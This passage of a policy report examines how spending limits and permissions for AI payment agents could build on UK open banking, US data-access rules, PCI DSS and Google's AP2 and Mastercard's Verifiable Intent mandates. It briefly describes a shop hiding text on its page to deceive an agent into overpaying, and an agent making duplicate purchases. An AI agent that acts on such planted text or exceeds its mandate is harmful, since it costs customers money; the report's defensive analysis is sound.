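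The limits are looser than they look in other respects. They apply to each consent separately, and a customer may give any number of consents, so two consents of £1,000 a month expose the customer to £2,000 a month. Somebody with several shopping and savings agents could easily lose track of the total. The end date is optional. A consent can stay active after 13 months without a payment, and the bank may not cut off access for inactivity alone. A profile for AI agents should not copy this feature, given the theft of Drift's long-lived tokens.

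The standard defines the fields and the arithmetic but sets no default amount. Open Banking Limited's *Variable Recurring Payments* requires the app either to let customers set the limits or to fill in figures that customers can change. The shared rule is only that a limit must exist and that the bank must enforce it, so no single number has to suit both a bookshop and an airline. This gives less help to a customer who accepts whatever figure the app suggests. Apps must keep the limits "sufficiently narrow" for the service, but that phrase can be interpreted broadly.

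### From savings accounts to utility bills

The first payments of this kind were limited to "sweeping", which means moving money between accounts that belong to the same person or business. According to the CMA's *Retail banking market investigation*, the regulator approved a requirement in July 2021 for the nine banks to support the payments for this purpose. Sweeping excludes online purchases and transfers into investments, and the consent fixes the receiving account. If the budgeting app moves £500 too much, the customer is inconvenienced but still has the money in savings. Restricting the destination probably did more to make this new kind of automated payment safe than any limit on the amount.

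Banks may not add restrictions to a sweeping consent, although they can still refuse a payment that exceeds the limit in their own online banking. This differs from the usual baseline, which firms are always free to tighten. Without this rule, a bank could describe a £10 limit as a safety measure when its main effect was to stop deposits from leaving. A shared standard for agents may have the same problem wherever the service that checks an agent's permissions also competes with the agent's maker.

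Payments to other parties took much longer because, although the technical standard allowed them, each bank and app needed a contract. On 2 June 2026, a group of banks, building societies and fintech companies launched a common scheme for these payments. Customers control who can collect money, how much, and for how long, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *UK Payments Initiative* (2026). The Paypers' *UK banks and fintechs launch open banking payment scheme* (2026) lists government bodies, utilities, charities and financial services among the first recipients.

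Duncan (2026), in *UK Finance proposes commercial model for ‘Wave 2’ cVRP*, reports that a banking trade body has proposed terms for online shopping that include options for purchase protection. The sector has extended the permission in stages, from the customer's own accounts to low-risk recipients, and may later extend it to shops. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise individual deployers to extend an agent's permissions in a similar way.

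The limits have become less strict. For payments other than sweeping, the technical standard lets an app create a consent without the limits or the recipient and supply the missing details with each payment, if the bank has agreed to this by contract. The new scheme's rule that payments must stay within limits the customer agreed therefore protects customers more than the consent format does.

The scheme is also developing a central fee for access, although access for sweeping is free. Competitors that set a common fee risk breaching competition law. In January 2026 the two responsible regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Payment Systems Regulator, said they would not prioritize an investigation of the fee for the first group of uses (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA PSR joint statement on open banking pricing models*, 2026). Firms that want to agree on both permissions and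 prices for agents might need a similar assurance.

### Security checks, authorization and refunds

UK open banking uses FAPI, a stricter form of OAuth that the OpenID Foundation developed for services such as banking. FAPI removes the less secure options that ordinary OAuth leaves open to developers. The app signs its requests, the app and the bank prove their identities to each other with digital certificates, and the access token works only for software that holds the matching certificate and key. Even if a thief stole both the token and the key, the bank would still enforce the limits in each customer's consent.

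Testing covers permissions and security. Open Banking Limited's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* lists a functional conformance tool, which checks an interface against the specification, and a security conformance tool for the security profile. Open Banking Limited also monitors the performance and availability of the nine banks' interfaces. These checks can show that a bank does what a permission code requires, but not that an app asked for the right codes or handles the data well afterwards.

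The FCA oversees the firms behind the apps. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a firm that reads accounts must register with the FCA, and a firm that starts payments must obtain its authorization. Both kinds of firm need insurance or a comparable guarantee. Approved firms can then join Open Banking Limited's Directory, a list that banks use to recognize them. A developer without FCA approval therefore cannot simply connect an app to customers' accounts, whereas anyone can publish a Model Context Protocol tool server.

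The same regulations require the customer's bank to refund an unauthorized payment, normally by the end of the next business day, even if a payment app started the transaction. The customer doesn't have to work out which company failed before getting the money back. The bank can then recover the money from the app's operator if the operator was responsible, and the operator has to prove that its part of the transaction worked correctly.

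This protection fits an AI agent's mistakes less well. If an agent misjudges the customer's finances and pays £100 to the agreed recipient within the agreed limits, the payment probably counts as authorized because the customer consented to payments of that kind. Separate UK rules, designed to reimburse people whom fraudsters trick into sending money, apply less clearly when a fraudster tricks an agent. The limits in the consent may therefore also determine how much a customer can lose without a right to a refund.

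Industry data cited by The Paypers in June 2026 show more than 37 million open banking payments a month. This is good evidence that a sector can run common permissions at scale, though it doesn't measure how many of those payments customers regretted.

### Section 1033 in the United States

The United States tried to reach a similar result with less direct control. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, gives consumers a right to their financial data. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule requiring banks to share that data, free of charge, with third parties a customer had authorized.

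The CFPB offered to recognize private bodies that write technical standards rather than create its own, provided that their decision-making was open and no single interest dominated it. In January 2025 it recognized the Financial Data Exchange, an industry group whose members include banks, fintech companies and the firms that carry data between them. A bank that followed a recognized body's standard could cite this as evidence that it had complied with the rule, but it was free to comply in another way.

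The standard-setter survived, but banks sued over the rule, the CFPB decided to reconsider it, and in October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the agency from enforcing it in the meantime. The replacement was still unpublished in August 2026, when *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (Berry, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was reviewing the proposal. *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the CFPB was moving to lift the ban on charging third parties for access. Experts expected either banks or fintech companies to sue, depending on how the new rule treated fees (Berry, 2026, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*).

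American banks can still adopt the Financial Data Exchange's standard voluntarily. But the Kansas City Fed's *Open Banking* lists a lack of standardization among the remaining barriers to open banking in the country. Fees could make common permissions less useful even where banks adopt them, since an app gains little from requesting transactions the same way at every bank if some banks charge more than the data is worth to it. The UK order addressed both problems by requiring the nine banks to use a common standard and to provide account data without charge.

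### No separate permissions for AI agents

Neither the UK nor the US system has adapted its permissions to AI agents. The 2024 US rule covers authorized third parties and has no separate category for agents. In version 4.0 of the UK standard, no permission code or payment field identifies an agent. The closest is a field for whether the customer is present when a payment happens, which defaults to absent. The bank can't distinguish an app that moves £50 every Friday from one whose AI model decides each day how much to move.

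An FCA-approved firm could nonetheless use an agent to make variable recurring payments today, and the bank would enforce the consent's limits without any change to the standard. The consent has no middle tier like the refund agent's, in which a person decides on larger amounts, so the bank either pays or refuses. To go over the limit, the app would have to request an ordinary single payment and ask the customer to approve it at the bank, and the app's developer would have to build that approval step.

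The UK will soon have an opportunity to add permissions for agents. The FCA's *Open banking takes next step forward with launch of UK Payments Initiative* supports the industry's plan for a new independent standards body, and Lewis Silkin's *UK Payments Initiative launches new open banking recurring payments scheme* (2026) notes that the FCA intends to consult on long-term rules by the end of 2026, subject to legislation. A field that identified agents would let banks adjust their fraud checks, for instance by examining a sudden run of payments just under the limit more closely. Banks could also more easily refuse agents that compete with their own, so the new body would need a rule on when refusal is allowed.

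## PCI DSS, a payment industry baseline enforced by contract

A regulator ordered UK banks to share permissions, but the card industry adopted a common security standard without such an order. The industry can enforce the standard because shops must accept the industry's terms to take cards. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, applies to organizations that store, process or transmit card data, or whose systems could affect the security of that data.

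### Five card brands, one standard

The card brands at first ran separate security programmes, so a shop that accepted several brands had to follow several sets of rules. They issued a common standard in December 2004. In 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain it, as Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security* recounts.

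The Council now publishes 15 standards, and an Executive Committee of card brand representatives sets its policy. Companies can join as participating organizations. A 64-member Board of Advisors represents them and may vote on new standards and major revisions before release, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The report mentions no seat for cardholders, whereas the original steering group for UK open banking included a consumer representative.

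Anyone can read the finished standard, but the PCI Security Standards Council's *Request for Comments* limited the June and July 2026 review of the current version to eligible stakeholders who first accepted a non-disclosure agreement.

### From card brand to bank to merchant

The Council writes the standard but does not enforce it. Under PCI DSS, the card brands and acquirers (the banks that receive card payments on merchants' behalf) decide who must comply and who must prove it. According to *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020), a merchant sends compliance reports to its acquirer to keep its account there, and the acquirer sends its own reports to the card brands to remain a member of their networks.

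Merchants remain responsible for these duties when they hire a contractor. If the retailer buys its refund agent from a vendor and the agent handles card numbers, the retailer must still ensure that the vendor protects them. This is a practical reason why the agent's profile bars all access to card numbers.

A merchant that breaks the rules risks a fine from the card brands, which SecurityMetrics' *PCI Requirement 7* puts at $5,000 to $100,000 a month, though the company sells compliance services and has a reason to stress the cost. The card brand's contract is with the bank, so the bank normally passes the fine on to the merchant. The bank can also close the merchant's account, which would hurt an online shop more than most fines.

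Lying about compliance carries less risk than these figures suggest. Some US state laws refer to PCI DSS, but Rahaman and colleagues found no mention of direct legal consequences for a merchant that answers its self-assessment untruthfully. The likely penalty is a fine after a breach, so a merchant has more reason to avoid breaches than to report its own failings beforehand.

### What the standard requires

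PCI DSS has 12 main requirements in six groups.

| Group | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Networks and systems | 1 and 2 | Change the default passwords on new equipment |
| Card data | 3 and 4 | Encrypt card numbers sent over the internet |
| Software weaknesses | 5 and 6 | Install critical security updates within 30 days |
| Access | 7, 8 and 9 | Give each user a separate login |
| Monitoring and testing | 10 and 11 | Log all access to card data |
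| Policy | 12 | Have a plan for responding to a breach |

Most of these requirements are duties of care, which firms may exceed, but a few are fixed limits on permission. For example, a merchant may not keep a card's security code after the payment has gone through, even if the code is encrypted or the merchant has a business reason to keep it.

An AI agent's deployer can violate such a limit unintentionally. Suppose a customer who wants a refund types the card's security code into the chat. Even if the agent did not ask for the code, a retailer that stores the full conversation in its logs now holds data that PCI DSS forbids it to keep. The retailer would need a program that removes the code before saving the log.

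### Self-assessment and outside assessment

How much proof a merchant must give depends on its size. Each card brand or bank sets its own levels, but Rahaman and colleagues give a version that roughly matches most of them.

| Level | Card transactions a year | Questionnaire and quarterly scans | On-site audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 6 million | Required | Required |
| 2 | 1 million to 6 million | Required | Required or optional |
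| 3 | 20,000 to 1 million | Required | Not required |
| 4 | Under 20,000 | Required | Not required |

In a scan, a Council-approved company probes the merchant's website from outside for known weaknesses. In an on-site audit, a Council-qualified assessor checks network and database settings and interviews employees. Most merchants are small, so no outsider inspects their internal systems.

Those merchants assess themselves. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire D for Merchants and Attestation of Compliance* (2024) is for merchants that don't qualify for a simpler form. An online shop that accepts card details on its own site is one example. The merchant examines its settings and documents, interviews staff, watches them carry out procedures, and marks each requirement as in place, not in place, not applicable or not tested. It then sends the form to its bank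 or the card brand.

Rahaman and colleagues found that a scanner could verify the answers to only 31 (about 9%) of the 340 questions in an earlier version of this form. For the other 309, a bank that orders no audit relies on the merchant's honesty and competence.

### Requirement 7, on access

Requirement 7 is the part of PCI DSS closest to a permission profile. Its central rule requires a firm to define who gets access to what, based on business needs, job functions, and the least privileges each job requires. WithPCI, an unofficial site that reproduces the standard, lists this rule under the title *An access control model is defined and includes granting access as follows*.

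Verizon's *Requirement 7* recommends an access matrix, a grid that matches each job to the systems and data it requires. Under the retailer's matrix, a support clerk might see the last four digits of a card number, a fraud analyst the whole number, and warehouse staff neither. The retailer's systems must then deny all other access.

The requirement mainly concerns employees, contractors and vendors, but WithPCI notes that parts of it also cover "service accounts", the logins that software uses. An AI agent normally uses one of these logins, so it could have its own row in the matrix. The refund agent's row would list permission to read orders but not card numbers.

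That row would leave out much of the refund agent's full profile. Requirement 7 covers which data and systems a user can access and with what privileges. It does not limit the size or daily number of refunds, and it does not require approval for large ones.

PCI DSS also leaves each firm to decide what access a job needs. One retailer could let its refund agent read a single customer's orders while another lets its agent read the whole order history, and both could comply if they had documented a business need. An assessor interviews staff, reads the firm's policies and checks whether actual access matches them. PCI DSS therefore requires every firm to have something like a permission profile but doesn't supply one.

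Larger firms have even more freedom under the "customized approach", which lets them meet the objective behind a requirement by their own method. Merchants that use the self-assessment questionnaire cannot choose this option. The same division seems sensible for AI agents, since a small shop is unlikely to invent a better control than the standard one, and nobody would verify that its control worked.

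### Six scanners and a deliberately flawed shop

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are discussing an industry body for AI testing and auditing, and PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) presents payment standards as a model for it. These standards are attractive because they turn broad questions of trust into testable technical requirements. In 2019, Rahaman and colleagues examined how good the tests were.

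Researchers built a working online shop and put 35 security flaws in it. An outside scanner could in principle detect 29 of them, and 26 of those were serious enough that a merchant must fix them to pass. The researchers then ordered scans from six companies, four of which were on the Council's approved list. After each scan, they fixed only what the scanning company required and ordered another, until the shop passed.

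| Scanner | Approved by the Council | Price | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4, which share a system | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

Even the best scanner passed the shop while it still had seven flaws, each of which should have made it fail. All six scanners passed it while it still sent sensitive information, such as login details, over an unencrypted connection. None detected SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form such as a login page.

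Some of these failures occurred because flaws are hard to find from outside. When Rahaman and colleagues ran four general website scanners on flaws that the card industry's scanners had missed, the general scanners missed most of them too.

Five of the six scanning companies also broke the Council's guidelines by passing the shop despite flaws they had found. Every scanner noticed that the shop's database was reachable from the internet, which is an automatic failure under the guidelines, but only Scanners 2 and 5 made the researchers fix it. Better technology would not solve this problem, because merchants choose and pay their scanning company, and a strict one may lose customers.

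Six scanners are a small sample, so the researchers also tested 1,203 real websites that take card payments. They checked for 17 flaws that they could look for without disrupting a live site. They found at least one of these flaws on 94% of the sites, and 86% had at least one that should have prevented the site from passing.

The share of certified sites that a thief could easily have robbed was probably well below 86%. The largest component of that figure, present on 63% of sites, was a missing check on whether code loaded from another company had been altered. A thief can exploit that only by tampering with the other company's code first. More direct openings were rarer, though 14% of sites sent sensitive information unencrypted, which is a lot for a flaw that no certified site should have. A database port was open to the internet on 5% of sites, and none used a default database password.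 Rahaman and colleagues also assumed that the sites had passed a scan, because banks require it, and did not confirm this for each one.

The Council passed the paper to the companies that run its tests for scanners, and told the researchers that it keeps changing those tests so that scanners cannot be tuned just to pass them. It also warns scanning companies or removes them from its list after customers complain. But it acknowledged that banks and card brands need more efficient ways to inspect compliance reports. Rahaman and colleagues suspect that banks do not thoroughly screen the millions of reports they receive, which would make the chain of contracts weakest where banks are supposed to enforce it.

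### Passing once and staying compliant

A firm can pass an assessment honestly and then let its controls slip. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) measures this with interim assessments, which take place several months before the annual one. Nearly all the firms in its data had passed an earlier assessment. In 2016, 55.4% of them still had every required control in place at the interim check, compared with 14.3% in 2023.

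Over the long run, compliance improved and then declined. Digital Transactions, a trade publication, reported from Verizon's earlier studies that the share of firms failing their interim assessments fell from 92.5% in 2013 to 88.9% in the 2014 report and 80% in the 2015 report. Verizon attributes the recent decline in compliance partly to the pandemic and partly to moving to a new version of the standard. The sample is also small, since the 2023 percentages fit a group of about 63 firms.

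Full compliance is a demanding measure, because a firm that misses one control out of hundreds fails it. On average, the firms in 2023 lacked only 4.5% of the controls they needed, though how serious that is depends on which controls were missing. The weakest area was regular security testing, where fewer than half the firms met every requirement.

Firms did much better on access control, with 87.3% fully meeting Requirement 7 in 2023, the second-best result of the 12 requirements. This may be partly because each firm writes its own access matrix and so has some control over how hard it is to follow. The result gives some hope that firms would keep written permissions for their AI agents up to date, but it is little evidence of how tight those permissions would be.

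The best-known breach of a firm that had passed happened in 2013, when thieves stole the details of 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target. Rahaman and colleagues note that Target was marked as compliant with PCI DSS at the time. The thieves got in with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor and reached the payment systems through Target's internal network. An outside scan of Target's website would not have revealed that route.

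Defenders of the standard usually reply that a breached firm's compliance had lapsed. The PCI Security Standards Council responded similarly when Verizon reported falling compliance in 2018. In *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*, the Council said that the standards help when "implemented and maintained properly" and that it has no part in enforcement.

This reply has some merit. Verizon's data show that lapses are common, so a firm could easily pass an assessment in spring and lose card data in autumn because it had since neglected a control. Such a breach would not be evidence that the control was badly designed.

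But lapses cannot explain the scanner study, because the shop already had the flaws when the scanning companies passed it. The reply also makes the standard very hard to test, because no breach can count against it if people treat every breach as proof that the firm was no longer compliant. And a bank that relies on a certificate needs to know whether a merchant is secure now, so finding out after a theft that the merchant was no longer compliant does little to help it.

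PCI DSS may still be useful despite this evidence. Rahaman and colleagues counted flaws rather than thefts, and most merchants might have had far more flaws without the standard. A proper test would compare losses at similar firms with and without the required controls.

### The Council's AI principles

In 2025 the PCI Security Standards Council published 20 principles for AI systems in payment environments, including agents that make payments for cardholders. The council sorted the principles by how strongly it recommends them.

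| Strength | AI systems and their deployers |
|---|---|
| Must | Meet all PCI requirements that already apply |
| Should not | Trust the AI with high-impact secrets or unprotected sensitive data; let it do work that requires formal acceptance of responsibility; have it generate passwords, keys or other secret values; let it create and deploy software with no person involved; give it access it does not need |
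| Should | Protect any card data the AI receives; log its actions and hold a named person responsible; test it before and during use; make it easy to switch off; guard against malicious input and malformed output; give it its own limited credentials; plan for it as a possible malicious insider; isolate it from other users' data and other AI systems |
| May | Let the AI use protected payment data; let it inform an approval decision and act once a person has decided; let it take fail-secure actions alone; use it to summarize data, produce documents and software, or talk to users |

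Many of these are duties of care, such as testing the system and planning for incidents. Others function as permissions, though they aren't called that, and correspond closely to entries in the refund agent's profile.

The rule on responsibility is an approval point that bars AI systems from giving management-level approval. The retailer could let its agent recommend a $240 refund but should not replace the supervisor with a second AI agent. Small refunds fit the principle if the retailer has approved them in advance. In its example of software updates, the Council accepts anything from a blanket approval to a separate decision for each system, depending on the risk.

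The credentials principle corresponds to the profile's identity entry. Each AI system should have credentials that the deployer can easily track and revoke. Where possible, these should be tied to that system so that a thief cannot reuse them.

The most original permission is for fail-secure actions, which reduce access when something seems wrong. During an attack, an AI system may isolate a machine or slow network traffic before a person approves. The refund agent could freeze refunds on a suspicious account by itself but need a supervisor to unfreeze them. A wrongly frozen refund is usually easier to correct than a wrongly paid one. However, the Council warns that attackers might exploit this power to shut down a service. Someone who sent the agent hundreds of fake fraud reports could stop honest customers from getting refunds.

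The principles contain no default amounts. The Council suggests giving AI systems single-use card numbers or payment tokens, and mentions limiting total spending, frequency, merchant and lifetime to reduce the risk further. But it describes those limits as beyond the scope of PCI requirements, so others must define them, including the designers of payment protocols for agents.

### Guidance without a binding rule for agents

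The Council describes the principles as "guidance only", and the single "must" repeats a duty that firms already had. Some of the other principles overlap with binding requirements, as the Council links the one on unnecessary access to Requirement 7 and the one on logging to Requirement 10. A merchant could therefore fail an assessment if its agent can read card numbers it doesn't need, but letting an agent approve large refunds in place of a manager may only go against the guidance.

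No specific rule for agents appears to have followed by July 2026. Alejandro Revilla, who founded the payment software project jPOS, writes that the current version of PCI DSS has "nothing to say" about them. The Council's other AI guidance, from March 2025, covers how assessors may use AI tools in their own work. In June 2026 the Council published guidance on alternative ways to meet its requirements. In July it published a comparison of PCI DSS with NIST's security framework, announced in *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (Malone, 2026). Supplements of this kind cannot add to PCI DSS.

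The 2026 consultation could eventually produce a rule, but the last major revision took three years to become fully mandatory. Version 4.0 introduced 64 new requirements in March 2022, and 51 of them remained optional until 31 March 2025 (Bloomfield, 2025, *Latest Insights from the PCI Security Standards Council*). On the same timetable, a rule for agents published in early 2027 might not bind merchants until 2030.

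## Spending mandates for agents that pay by card

The PCI Council's AI principles suggest limiting an agent's spending but don't define the limits. Card networks and technology companies are now defining them with mandates, which are signed records of what a customer has authorized an agent to buy or pay.

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to work alongside AP2 and published the first draft in March 2026. Both rely on digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code for a record, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the record and that it hasn't changed since.

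### What the customer signs and who checks it

The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase into two mandates.

| | Checkout mandate | Payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Limits the customer can set | Merchants, items and quantities | Amount, total budget, frequency, payees, cards and dates |
| Who checks the limits | The merchant | The credential provider and, where applicable, the card network |

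The credential provider is the wallet or bank that holds the card details and releases a payment token for the purchase. The merchant signs the final cart. Both mandates contain a digital fingerprint of that cart, so a thief cannot attach a payment mandate to a different one. The merchant's payment processor checks this link before taking the money.

The agent drafts both mandates, but the customer approves them on a separate screen that AP2 calls a trusted surface. No AI model may run this screen, and ordinary code must carry out every check. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* justifies these rules by assuming that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treating every agent as a potential attacker, much as David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends.

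Having two mandates also limits what each party learns. The merchant can check the items without knowing the customer's price ceiling, and it signs the cart, including the price, before it receives a mandate. A merchant that knew the ceiling could charge that amount. The merchant might still trick the agent into revealing the ceiling.

The card issuer, which is the customer's bank, might not receive the payment mandate or a signal in the transaction that an agent was involved, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. An issuer that receives only the card data can tell that the card is valid but not whether the purchase fits the customer's instructions. If it has doubts, it can challenge the payment through existing methods, such as a prompt in the customer's banking app.

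AP2 lets a trusted agent provider, the company that supplies the agent, sign with its own key in place of the customer after the customer consents. The key in AP2's worked example is labelled as an agent provider's. If the customer later denies having agreed, the main evidence comes from a company that may itself be at fault.

### With the customer present, and without

When the customer is present, the agent fills a cart, and the customer sees the exact items and price before signing the mandates. The agent only passes them along. AP2 acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout could often replace this procedure, so mandates matter most when the customer is absent.

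A customer who does not plan to be present for the purchase signs "open" mandates, which contain conditions instead of a final cart and name the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it creates "closed" mandates for that cart, signs them with its private key, and presents them with the open ones. The merchant and the credential provider then check whether the cart meets the customer's conditions. Someone who copies an open mandate cannot use it without the agent's private key, whereas anyone who held the tokens stolen from Drift could use them.

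Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) uses a similar chain of signatures and gives each one a typical lifetime.

| Signed record | Who signs | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's card credential | Credential provider | About 1 year |
| A final purchase, with the customer present | Customer's device | About 15 minutes |
| Limits for an absent customer | Customer's device | 24 hours to 30 days |
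| The agent's purchase within those limits | Agent | About 5 minutes |

AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, but doesn't require one. One of AP2's examples is an instruction to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, which could take weeks. A 30-day mandate gives the agent time to wait for the drop, but also gives an attacker 30 days to deceive the agent.

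AP2's *Flow Examples* describes how a merchant or credential provider can return an error that brings an absent customer back to approve the final cart. The merchant or credential provider decides when to require this approval, whereas the refund agent's profile fixes the threshold in advance.

### One pair of shoes

AP2's *Payment Mandate* and *Checkout Mandate* describe the payment and checkout sides of the same purchase. A customer authorizes an agent to spend up to $200 on one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers, women's size 9, from a shop called Demo Merchant. The mandates expire after one hour. The agent finds the sneakers for $199 and signs both closed mandates within 20 seconds of receiving its authority.

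The first row below is AP2's example, and the others change one detail at a time.

| What the agent tries to buy | Result |
|---|---|
| The sneakers for $199 | The purchase goes through |
| The sneakers for $219 | The credential provider refuses, because the price is over $200 |
| The sneakers for $199 from another shop | The credential provider refuses, because the shop is not on the list |
| Different shoes for $150 from Demo Merchant | Demo Merchant must refuse, because the item is not on the list |
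| The sneakers for $199 after 61 minutes | Both refuse, because the mandates have expired |

The $219 purchase fails whether the agent misread the price or a hostile web page deceived it, because the credential provider checks it by comparing two numbers.

The limit on items is weaker because it depends on the merchant. The credential provider receives a fingerprint of the cart, not its contents, so it can't tell that the agent chose the wrong shoes. Demo Merchant can see the mismatch but would make a sale by ignoring it. The signed cart and the mandate would expose this in a dispute, which gives an established shop a reason to be honest but is less of a deterrent to a fraudulent shop that expects to close within a month.

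The specification is inconsistent about the units of its price ceiling. The definition requires a whole number of cents, so $200 appears as 20000, but an example on the same page sets a ceiling of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. If one credential provider read 20000 as dollars, it would approve a $20,000 purchase. A version 0.2 could easily fix this, but the inconsistency shows why a shared format needs conformance tests like those in UK open banking.

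### A bad purchase within the limits

Suppose Demo Merchant normally sells the sneakers for $140. It raises the price to $199 and hides text on the page that describes this to the agent as a rare discount. The agent accepts this claim and buys the sneakers. The shop, item, price and time all satisfy the mandate, so every check passes and the customer overpays by $59.

AP2's designers list this threat and answer that the limits cap the loss, here at $200, even when the agent chooses badly. That is a real benefit, but a small one unless the customer sets a tight limit.

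Broader instructions leave more room for a bad choice. Mastercard gives the example "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". Verifiable Intent can enforce the amount and the merchant, but treats details such as brand, colour and size as information only. A child's racket for $290 would pass unless the customer had also restricted the purchase to particular products. Listing acceptable products takes effort, and the agent drafts the list. An agent that was deceived before the customer signed may have put the wrong racket on the consent screen, and the customer has to notice it.

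Being able to undo a purchase may therefore help customers more than another spending limit. In research by the payments company Worldpay, 58% of UK consumers called the ability to cancel within 24 hours essential, compared with 46% who wanted clear spending limits. In AP2's example, the merchant signs a cart that includes its 30-day returns policy, so the customer could prove that the merchant had promised to take the sneakers back.

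### Counting what the agent has already spent

A $200 mandate for one pair of sneakers could also end in two purchases. AP2 forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless it has received a signed rejection of the previous attempt, and instructs developers to protect those rejections from the AI model. AP2 allows credential providers, networks and payment processors to refuse overlapping purchases but does not require them to. If none of them does, a malicious or badly built agent could buy two pairs for $398. By contrast, a UK bank that handles a variable recurring payment must track the payments itself.

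For repeat purchases, AP2 offers a budget, which the checker enforces by adding up earlier payments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a customer who allows an agent to spend $300 a month on groceries. If the agent has spent $240 and tries to spend another $70, the total would reach $310, so the payment should fail.

A cumulative spending limit is simple to enforce when one credential provider sees every payment. If the customer lets the agent use two cards from different providers, one might see $150 of spending and the other $90. Each would approve a $70 purchase, even if the combined total of $310 exceeded the limit.

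EMVCo, the technical body that maintains the specifications for chip cards, wants to solve this with a shared record, which EMVCo (2026) calls Intent Services. Firms involved in a payment could register a customer's mandate, look up its current state, and update it as the agent spends. In the grocery example, both providers would see the $240. Customers would have somewhat less privacy, because the service would gather information that AP2 is designed to keep separate. EMVCo's draft provides for authorized retrieval only, so the loss of privacy depends largely on who gets authorization.

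### Who is writing the rules

The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, announced its work on agents on 28 April (FIDO Alliance, 2026). It created an agent authentication group to work on how people can safely delegate actions to agents. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair it, with vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. The alliance's Payments Technical Working Group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is responsible for specifications for purchases. Google contributed AP2 and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent as starting points.

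EMVCo began its own work on agent payments in November 2025 (EMVCo, 2025). The work focuses on cards and on permissions that last over time.

A separate initiative concerns the agent's identity. Banks must already verify their customers under "know your customer" rules, and *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) reports a warning from an executive at Ant Digital Technologies that verifying agents will be their next compliance challenge. Ant International, Mastercard and Visa are developing a common way for card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces to recognize trusted agents. *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026), from The Straits Times, reports that they are working through BuildFin.ai, a platform convened by Singapore's central bank. Each network or wallet would keep its own approval and risk checks, so an agent recognized everywhere could still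 have very different permissions from one wallet to the next.

All three efforts were at an early stage in the autumn of 2026.

| Effort | What it would standardize | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO Alliance | How customers authorize agents, and how others verify it | Working groups active since April; its chief executive still described the main tasks as work ahead on 18 September |
| EMVCo | A shared record of a mandate and its use | Draft framework on 1 September; public comments closed on 30 September |
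| Know-Your-Agent | How networks and wallets recognize agents | Companies announced on 10 September that they had begun |

Andrew Shikiar, chief executive of the FIDO Alliance, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that no single company should vouch for every agent. EMVCo has a framework but no specification yet, and PYMNTS notes that nobody has to adopt the framework yet. Merchants were unlikely to face a binding rule from any of these groups by December 2026, given how slowly the card industry phased in the last major version of PCI DSS.

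The large companies in charge bring advantages. A mandate is useless if merchants and wallets ignore it, and Visa and Mastercard can contractually require almost every shop to support it, as they do with PCI DSS. Google and OpenAI build the agents that would have to carry the mandates. The FIDO Alliance already certifies products against its other specifications, so it has the experience to test agents later.

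But the same companies have a stake in the details. Google and OpenAI would benefit if merchants trusted only a short list of agent providers that included them. Mastercard and Visa earn money from card payments and might give less attention to mandates for bank transfers, which AP2's designers also plan to support. These four companies and CVS Health all have reasons to prefer rules that make someone else pay for an agent's mistakes.

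A chair sets the agenda but does not decide alone. The alliance intends to review and develop the contributions with its members, and Mastercard designed Verifiable Intent to work with other payment networks. But FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* opens participation to members and directs non-members to join. No consumer organization is among the chairs. A consumer seat like the one in UK open banking would be valuable because the limits are supposed to express what consumers want.

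So far these groups are agreeing on fields and checks but have set no default amounts. The fields seem to be converging with those in the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a separate format associated with OpenAI. Its *Delegate payment* also lets a customer's payment details carry a maximum amount, a merchant and an expiry time. The example given there allows one payment of up to $100.

### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

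Neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent specifies who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing, and both leave dispute handling out of scope. AP2 does supply evidence that networks can use when they write liability rules. For now, who pays depends on laws and contracts that predate AI agents, and how they apply is partly uncertain.

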